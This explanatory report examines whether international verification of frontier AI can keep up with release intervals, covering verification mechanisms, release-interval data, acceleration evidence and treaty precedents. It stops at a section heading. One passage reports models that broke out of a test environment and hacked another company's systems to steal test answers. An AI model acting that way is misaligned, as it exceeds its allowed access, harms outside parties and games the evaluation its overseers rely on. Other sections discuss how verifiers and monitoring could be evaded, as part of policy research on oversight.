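# Can international verification keep pace with frontier AI releases?

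## What international verification of AI means and why its speed matters

International verification of AI means gathering evidence that lets one country judge whether another is keeping an agreed rule about advanced AI. Such a rule might cap the size of a training run or require a safety test before a company releases a new model. It would apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments have no working scheme of this kind yet. Arms-control treaties, inspection regimes and technical standards have usually taken years to set up, while the leading developers now replace their strongest models every two to three months.

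### From training to release

A developer makes a frontier model in stages, and a government can check something different at each one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, the developer first collects and filters data. In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This computing power is usually called compute, and the size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of single arithmetic operations. Pre-training is hard to hide because it needs so much hardware. A government might want to know where the chips are, who is using them and how large the run was.

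In post-training, the developer refines the base model, for example by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and alternates training with tests until the model behaves as intended. This takes less compute and more labour than pre-training. A government might ask for the test results, or for evidence that the developer trained the model to have the safeguards it promised. A rule that counts only pre-training compute misses this stage, even though many recent gains have come from teaching models to reason in explicit steps and giving them more time to do so.

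A company can then use the model internally before releasing it to customers. Outsiders know little about this stage. A government might want to check which models a company runs in-house, whether it uses them to design their successors, and how well it contains them.

Developers often release a model in two steps, first to chosen customers (a limited release) and then to anyone through an app or a programming interface (a general release). Some also publish the model's parameters for download, which makes it an open-weight model and its release impossible to undo. Developers keep changing models after release, often by further fine-tuning, so a government relying on an earlier test would want to know whether testers examined the version now in use.

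### What counts as verification

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. It calls the state trying to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state weighing the evidence the Verifier; in a mutual agreement, each state is both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) emphasizes that a verification mechanism makes one party more confident that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Because confidence comes in degrees, the parties have to decide how much they need before anyone can say how long a check will take.

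States can do some verification without the other side's permission. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, and intelligence services can investigate its purpose. But one state cannot reliably learn from a distance what another state's computers are calculating, so Harack and colleagues expect verification to rely mostly on cooperative methods, in which the Prover opens its chips, records or staff to scrutiny. The evidence that reassures a rival may also reveal commercial or military secrets.

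Three related activities are easy to confuse with verification. The first is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluation produces a finding about a model, whereas verification gives a foreign government grounds to believe the finding. Either can fail without the other. A company may test its model well but be unable to convince the Chinese or US government of the result. Two governments may also verify that a model passed a test that measures nothing useful.

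Domestic regulation covers companies within a government's own jurisdiction. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines the implementation of one example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53. A regulator can usually compel a local company to hand over documents, but no state has that power over another. For international verification, Scher and Thiergart also assume that a well-resourced government, not just a company, is trying to defeat the checks, though they expect many of the same tools to work in both settings.

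Enforcement is what the parties do once the evidence points to a violation. The distinction between verification and enforcement is less clear when the check is built into the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI* that some verification technologies could also prevent violations, because whoever controls chips can withhold them.

### From a broad aim to a checkable claim

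To verify that a country is "developing AI responsibly", someone must first turn that aim into a claim about particular chips, models or training runs that evidence could disprove. Amodo, an engineering firm with a stake in the field because it builds verification hardware, offers several such claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

Verification could involve checking a claim that a given data centre only runs models and does not train them. Training a large model across many chips means moving huge volumes of data between them, while a chip answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and a very slow link to everything outside, which would be enough for sending answers but too slow for taking part in a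 large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. The limit does not rule out small-scale fine-tuning within the group, so the parties would have to define "train" in writing.

A Prover might also claim that a model passed an agreed test. The Verifier has to know that the tested model is the one deployed, since the Prover could submit a weaker model and deploy a stronger one. The Prover also needs to keep its model secret, and the Verifier its test questions. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and shows neither of them the other's data. If the same sealed code and parameters later serve the public, the test result also applies to the deployed model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a determined state. Even a perfectly secure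 environment would not make the test a good one, and *Summary* (2026), an update of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still describes AI capabilities as outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

The claim that no training run exceeded a set size is harder to verify, because it requires showing that something did not happen anywhere. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a register of what its chips did. The Verifier confirms as many entries as it can, and the data centre then shows that the unconfirmed hours are too few to hide a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If the limit is also 10²⁵ FLOP and the Verifier confirms 95% of the month's work, the remaining 5% is far too little for a forbidden run. But twenty such data centres with the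 same gap would together have enough. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, and Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

### Three approaches

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a US-based organisation that brings together American and Chinese researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complements. Mechanisms that other researchers have proposed suggest what each type might include.

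Oversight relies on inspectors, auditors, interviewers and employees who report wrongdoing. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes highly because they have strong precedents and can help check almost any claim. However, they work only if someone is given access and others then believe that person's account.

In this setting, proof means evidence that a Verifier can check without taking the Prover's word. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already show an outsider that a particular event took place without revealing anything about the model's parameters or data. Cryptography can establish which program ran, but not whether the program is safe, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for verification.

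Infrastructure covers the chips and buildings. Proposals range from fitting existing machines with tamper-detecting power meters to having rival states jointly build and guard neutral data centres. Such equipment could reduce the need for visiting inspectors, provided every party trusts it. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will take more research and testing.

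### Set-up time, check time and revision time

"Fast enough" can mean three things. Set-up time runs from the decision to create a verification scheme to its first working check. Check time is how long one check takes, from when the checkers gain access to when they have a usable result. Revision time is how long it takes to update an outdated rule, threshold or test. All three are measured against the release interval, the time between one release of a developer's strongest model and the next. Check time must also fit inside the access window, the period before release when outside testers can use the model.

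Estimates of how long verification would take to set up vary widely by method. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments gave them access. They estimate that one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and monitor its work, could be designed and tested in under two years, but it would then have to be fitted to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think rules about data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief disagreed more sharply about hardware that could satisfy rival states. Some thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible. At the present pace, a developer would replace its best model eight to twelve times in two years.

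A scheme can do well on one of these durations and badly on another. Monitoring devices in every data centre would take years to install but could then report continuously. Once they were in place, a limit on training compute might be quick to check. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a threshold that caught every dangerous model in one year may miss some in the next. If every signatory must agree to each change in the threshold, revisions will be far too slow, even if checks are quick. Similarly, a laboratory could test a model within a week, but the result would be useless if the test was out of date. Many common capability tests already are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, or have lost their value because models trained on the questions.

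### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, most writing on AI verification was about agreements that governments might one day want. Events that summer made the need for such agreements look more immediate. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in June showing that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code going into its codebase. Meanwhile, the US government was restricting new models with few published rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, at first offering it in tiers with limited access.

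Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked other companies. They entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a verification scheme that started at release would have missed it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

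A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to do AI research. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, arguing that competition keeps any single company or country from doing so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

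The letter is good evidence of what many insiders fear, but weaker evidence that their fears are justified. About 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed on the first day, according to a count that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, noted that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims. IFP found real support for the view that AI is taking over more of AI research, but less agreement about the consequences. Anthropic's measurements suggested that capabilities had begun to grow faster, while the research group Epoch AI saw no speed-up as of August. IFP nonetheless favoured preparing now, and proposed that "pacing" should mean setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and moving resources elsewhere once a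 company crosses one. Checking compliance would require looking at how companies use models internally, the stage that outsiders see least.

### The main bodies

Several organisations could carry out parts of an international scheme or serve as models for it:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI institute, meaning a government body that tests advanced AI. It was the AI Safety Institute until 2025.
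- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is its British counterpart.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the AI institutes of nine countries and the EU. It too dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts.
- The China AI Development and Safety Research Network is the work of researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to China Focus.
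- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, studies which of its methods might carry over to AI.

The United States and China also have a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, both of which are the subject of Brookings' November event *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that building durable arrangements between the two countries will take at least one to two years. One obstacle is that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a claim to responsibility for AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier models, so American testers who wanted to compare results would not yet know which one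 to contact.

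## Measuring how quickly frontier models change

The interval between releases depends on what counts as a release. Companies sell several models at once, offer some only to selected customers and revise others without renaming them. The table below includes a model only if it was general-purpose, available to any customer and stronger than anything its developer already sold.

### Flagship releases since mid-2025

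Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) gives the release dates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. The remaining dates come from Epoch AI, whose list of OpenAI and Google models runs to May 2026.

| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
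| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
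| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | – |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |

The median interval is 62.5 days for Anthropic, 66.5 for OpenAI and 123.5 for Google, so "every two to three months" fairly describes Anthropic and OpenAI. Google looks slower, but two intervals are weak evidence. The OpenAI and Google medians cover only the period up to spring 2026. Both companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which appear as competitors on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

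Small changes to the rule alter these figures. Anthropic's median rises to 70 days without Sonnet 4.5, which belonged to the company's mid-priced line but outscored Opus 4.1 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's median falls to 49 days with GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 that the table leaves out. Google released both Gemini 3 models as "previews", so a treaty that exempted previews would not have covered them.

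The median also doesn't show when releases cluster. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only 12 days apart, so a verifier that needed a month per model would have had to check both at once.

### Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, 84 days later, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, after another 69 days. Customers could use Fable 5 for only 65 of the 84 days before Fable 5.1, because Anthropic suspended access from 12 June to 1 July.

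A single team that needed 90 days to check each model, starting with Fable 5 on its launch day, would have finished on 7 September, six days after Fable 5.1 replaced that model. If it had then checked Fable 5.1, it would have finished on 6 December, almost four weeks after the release of Fable 5.2. A team falls further behind with every model if each check takes longer than the time between releases.

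Anthropic's own benchmark results suggest that models can change substantially between versions numbered like minor revisions, such as 5.1 and 5.2, so a verifier who skipped the later checks could miss important changes. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. On a cybersecurity test, the score of Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, rose from 61.7% to 76.3%.

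Checking only the strongest model would also be unsafe. On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, which it described as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. The table omits Opus 5 because it was not Anthropic's strongest model, but a rule about dangerous capabilities would probably have to cover it.

### Four ways to measure the pace

Counting every release gives the highest rate. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) counted about 20 releases a month by major developers since November 2025, or two every three days. That rate had not risen by August 2026. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted only flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto notes that much of this fall came from more companies entering the race.

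The industry-wide figure helps a verifier decide how many testers to hire. The average number of checks in progress equals the average time a check takes divided by the average gap between releases. If a check takes two weeks, a verifier will have about nine under way on average if it covers every release in Tunguz's count, or about two if it uses Segreto's narrower count.

The time between a single developer's releases matters more for deadlines, because it determines how long a result stays relevant. Segreto puts Anthropic's average gap at 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 up to mid-July, and OpenAI's at 103, 52 and 35 over the same periods. These gaps are shorter than those in the table partly because Segreto defines a flagship more loosely. The counts are also imperfect. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's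 Muse Spark in April 2026, with a score close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Based on Segreto's figures, a verifier would need a standing team for each developer and would have to produce a result within about a month.

A scheme could instead reserve its full checks for large steps in capability. Tunguz found a median gap of about 3.5 months between new models that raised the best score by at least three points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. That would give inspectors more time, but the data cover less than ten months, which is long enough for only two or three such gaps. A three-point gain on a general index may also mean little for a specific danger, such as help with building a biological weapon. The verifier would still need a quick screening test for every release, because the size of a step is unknown until someone has tested the model.

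The length of task a model can finish is a measure of capability that doesn't depend on counting releases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's older estimate was that this length doubled every seven months. METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the pace after that update at about tenfold a year, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

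This measure is mainly relevant to how quickly an agreement must be revised. For example, an agreement might require extra safeguards once models can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and be signed when the best models can only do one-hour tasks. Models would reach the threshold after three doublings, which would take 21 months at the older rate and 11 at the newer one. Negotiators who needed two years to revise the threshold would be too late at either rate.

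However, task length is becoming harder to use as a measure of capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that timing a person on a month-long task takes a month, and by then a new model may be halfway to release.

### Whether progress has accelerated

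More frequent releases can look like faster progress even when research moves at a constant speed. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month. If the company releases a model every six months, its best public model is three months out of date on average. If it switches to monthly releases, the average delay falls to half a month, and the public sees a one-time gain of 2.5 points.

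Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in four ways. The first version keeps only models that set a new record on release. The second keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third uses the best score available on each day. The fourth draws a straight line between successive records, so that a burst of small releases is not mistaken for a speed-up.

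The researchers applied these versions to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks; METR's task lengths; a mathematics index; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. They then compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, by fitting each one to the earlier data and testing how well it predicted the following six months.

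Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, however the researchers prepared the data. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for models that reason in explicit steps. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has just a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training, so progress may have sped up less in other areas.

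This April study supports one change of pace, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but not a curve that keeps getting steeper, since several such curves fitted the data about equally well. It is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's later finding, which IFP cites, that progress had not recently sped up as of August 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on private company data, has since found signs of a newer acceleration at Anthropic. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when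 models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. For a scheme covering several companies, 1.4 is the safer starting point, though one developer may already have reached 1.9.

### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

The time other models take to catch up with the best ones sets a different deadline for verifiers. Once a capability appears in a model that anyone can download, restricting access to the original model achieves much less.

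Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a score that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. These comparisons are rough. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score, for example, runs from 148 to 159.

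Epoch AI's estimate for China covers a longer period, from 2023 to the end of 2025. Over that time, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The gap has probably narrowed since. The highest-scoring open-weight models on Epoch AI's 2026 list are Chinese, so if open-weight models trail by four months, the best Chinese models cannot trail by much more.

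At the current release interval, about two new flagships come out every four months. A scheme that took six months to agree on safeguards for a newly discovered capability would often finish after models with that capability could be downloaded. The lag would help a joint US-Chinese scheme somewhat, because testers who found a dangerous capability in an American model would likely have a few months to prepare a test before a Chinese model reached the same level. But public scores measure only the lag between released models, and companies in either country may have stronger unreleased ones.

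### Why release may be the wrong event to start from

Anthropic's strongest model reached outsiders well before the date in the table above. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The general public got a model of that class in June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. At launch, the company described Fable 5's less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. A verifier who waited for general release would have started six to ten weeks late, not counting the time when only Anthropic's staff could use the model.

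Internal use of a model can change how fast the next one arrives. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer, working with Claude, merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Outside reviewers have struggled to keep up with developments inside AI companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July and four days before Fable 5.2 came out. The reviewers had unusually good access, so better access alone would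 not have eliminated the delay.

Release dates can also miss later changes, because companies keep modifying their products after release. Fable 5 used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect risky requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic later loosened the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. An inspector who confirmed only that the model's parameters were unchanged would have missed this, even though users could now get answers that the original product withheld.

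An agreement could measure time from a model's first substantial internal use and require a shorter check whenever a company gives a new group access or weakens a safeguard. This would catch more of the important changes than measuring from public release, whose date nobody can dispute, but it would rely on companies to report events that outsiders cannot see.

### Could automated research shorten the interval to weeks or days?

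In IFP's worst case, automated research would produce capability jumps at least as large as the one Mythos brought every week or every day. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they could fully automate AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast from METR is that more than 99% of research tasks will be automated in 2032. In an experiment IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%.

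The METR assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence because it covers the whole company's speed, not a single project's. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. He says a naive extrapolation suggests that AI systems could be fully running their own improvement within a year.

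Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. Staff opinion is a poor substitute for that evidence. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that an employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

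There are also reasons to expect slower change. IFP notes that full automation might merely sustain the present trend if good training data run short or if gains in mathematics and coding don't carry over to messier work. Segreto argues that release intervals shortened recently partly because companies stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began selling smaller upgrades, a change they can make only once. If each company's own trend continued, Anthropic would reach daily releases around 2031 and OpenAI around 2033. Segreto is sceptical of these dates because another halving of the interval would need a new cause, such as faster training or self-automating research.

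On present evidence, the interval between releases could plausibly fall to three to five weeks, and a verification scheme should be able to handle that. This rough estimate assumes that a company starts from an interval of 70 days and uses all its extra speed to release equally large improvements more often. Doubling the pace of research would then cut the interval to 35 days, and tripling it, near the top of METR's range, would cut it to 23. Weekly releases would require a tenfold speed-up and daily releases a seventyfold one. Intervals of days would therefore take a much larger acceleration than anyone has measured.

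So far, Anthropic does not seem to have used its extra speed to release models more often. Its last two releases came after intervals of 84 and 69 days, about as long as the 73- and 70-day intervals between November 2025 and April 2026, although METR estimates that its models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Each release has instead been a bigger step. If research sped up tenfold, the company might still announce a new model every two months while its internal models changed every week, and a verifier watching only release dates would miss the speedup.

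## Negotiating an agreement that can be updated between releases

Governments would have to revise an AI agreement many times after writing it. Arms-control treaties have usually been slow to write, but in fields such as shipping and ozone protection, governments have found ways to change the rules without negotiating a new treaty each time.

### How long earlier agreements took

The table below covers eight agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. The Additional Protocol later gave those inspectors wider access. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of US and Soviet missiles, while START I and New START capped the two sides' long-range nuclear forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons. The Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's programme in return for sanctions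 relief. The Council of Europe's convention, the only one of the eight about AI, commits governments to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the technology spreads.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signature | Entry into force | First inspection | Years from talks to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 | 6.5 |
| CWC | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 17 |
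| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 6.6 |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 | 12.7 |
| Additional Protocol | 1993 | September 1997 (first country) | December 1997 | 1998 | 5 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 1.9 |
| Iran nuclear deal | October 2013 | July 2015 (agreed, unsigned) | January 2016 | January 2016 | 2.3 |
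| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | Needs five ratifications; not in force at the end of 2025 | None planned | – |

The starting dates are approximate because private contacts usually come before formal talks. The NPT's inspection date is the year its first safeguards agreement, with Finland, took effect. The median for the seven agreements with inspections is 6.5 years. A developer that released a flagship model every 65 days would release about 36 in that time.

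Politics accounts for much of the delay. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, and they did not resume until March 1985. Moscow then refused a deal on intermediate-range missiles unless Washington also limited missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987, and just over nine months later the two countries signed a treaty with the most intrusive inspection rules they had ever accepted.

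START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it, and the treaty could not take effect until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined. Inspections began within three months of it taking effect.

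The technical work for past arms control treaties usually took between nine months and two years. An IAEA committee wrote the model inspection agreement for the NPT in about nine months. The CWC set a minimum of two years between opening for signature and entry into force, which gave a preparatory commission time to write procedures and train inspectors. Entry into force ended up taking more than four years, mainly because countries were slow to ratify. New START took 11 months to negotiate, partly because both sides could adapt inspection methods they had used for almost 15 years.

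An interim deal with Iran took effect even faster. The parties agreed to it on 24 November 2013, and the IAEA began checking it on 20 January 2014, 57 days later. Its inspectors were already working in Iran and knew the main sites.

One developer would make four to 11 flagship releases in nine months to two years. Even that timeline is optimistic for AI, because these inspectors already knew how to count missiles and measure uranium. Harack and colleagues estimated five years for data-centre rules.

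### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The fastest well-known precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since October 1958 but could not agree on inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July the negotiators met in Moscow, gave up on inspections and finished a treaty in ten days. Ministers signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

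The negotiators could drop inspections because they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

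An AI agreement made the same way would cover only what governments can observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. Governments might finish negotiating it between two releases, but it would not cover post-training or internal use.

Agreeing on a limit first and working out the checks later can also fail. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but American critics doubted that anyone could measure the explosions accurately enough. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after the two countries had negotiated a new verification protocol.

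These cases cannot show how long an AI agreement would take. They leave out failures, such as the talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons, which ran from 1995 to 2001 and then collapsed. The cases also aren't independent, since New START was quick partly because it followed the slower START I talks. Most importantly, missiles changed little during negotiations, which is unlikely to be true of AI. The CWC is the most similar to an AI agreement in one respect, because its inspectors visit private companies' plants, and it took the longest to negotiate.

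### Ways to change rules without a new treaty

An ordinary treaty amendment binds a country only after that country ratifies it. In the United States, this usually requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Negotiators can avoid or postpone ratification in several ways.

Negotiators can keep the treaty short and put the numbers and lists in a technical annex that is easier to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its lists of chemicals. After a country proposes a change, the convention's executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council is in favour, members have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces its approval. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the full conference of members.

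Real cases can take longer. In October 2018, seven months after a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing the Novichok family of poisons. The change took effect in June 2020.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits by "adjustment". Members must receive the proposal at least six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries present and a majority of the developed countries present. Six months after the treaty's depositary circulates the adjustment, it binds every member, including those that voted against it.

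Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol don't need ratification, but they apply only to chemicals it already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. In London in June 1990, members agreed to a set of adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect in just over eight months and the amendment in just over 25, so avoiding ratification saved about 17 months.

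Amendments to SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, take effect unless enough governments object, a procedure known as tacit acceptance. A committee of the International Maritime Organization adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority, and governments then have a set period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment takes effect six months after that period ends unless the objectors make up more than a third of the governments or represent at least half the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects in time is not bound. The 1960 version of the convention required two-thirds of members to accept each amendment explicitly, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Under tacit acceptance, new security rules for ships and ports took effect about 18 months after governments adopted them in December 2002.

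Provisional application allows countries to follow an agreement before it formally binds them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013 and said it would apply the treaty provisionally. International inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the treaty entered into force for Syria. Countries could likewise apply a revised threshold at once while their parliaments considered it, although any of them could stop applying it at short notice.

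Finally, a US president can make an executive agreement without the Senate's two-thirds vote, sometimes with approval from a simple majority in both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon got that approval for a 1972 agreement with Moscow that froze the number of missile launchers, and it took effect about four months after he signed it. US law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any militarily significant arms limit, and nobody has tested whether a cap on AI training would count as one. A deal that rests on one president's authority is also easy for the next to abandon. The United States left the Iran deal, which was a political commitment rather than a binding executive agreement, less than three years after the parties concluded it.

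### Changing one threshold under each procedure

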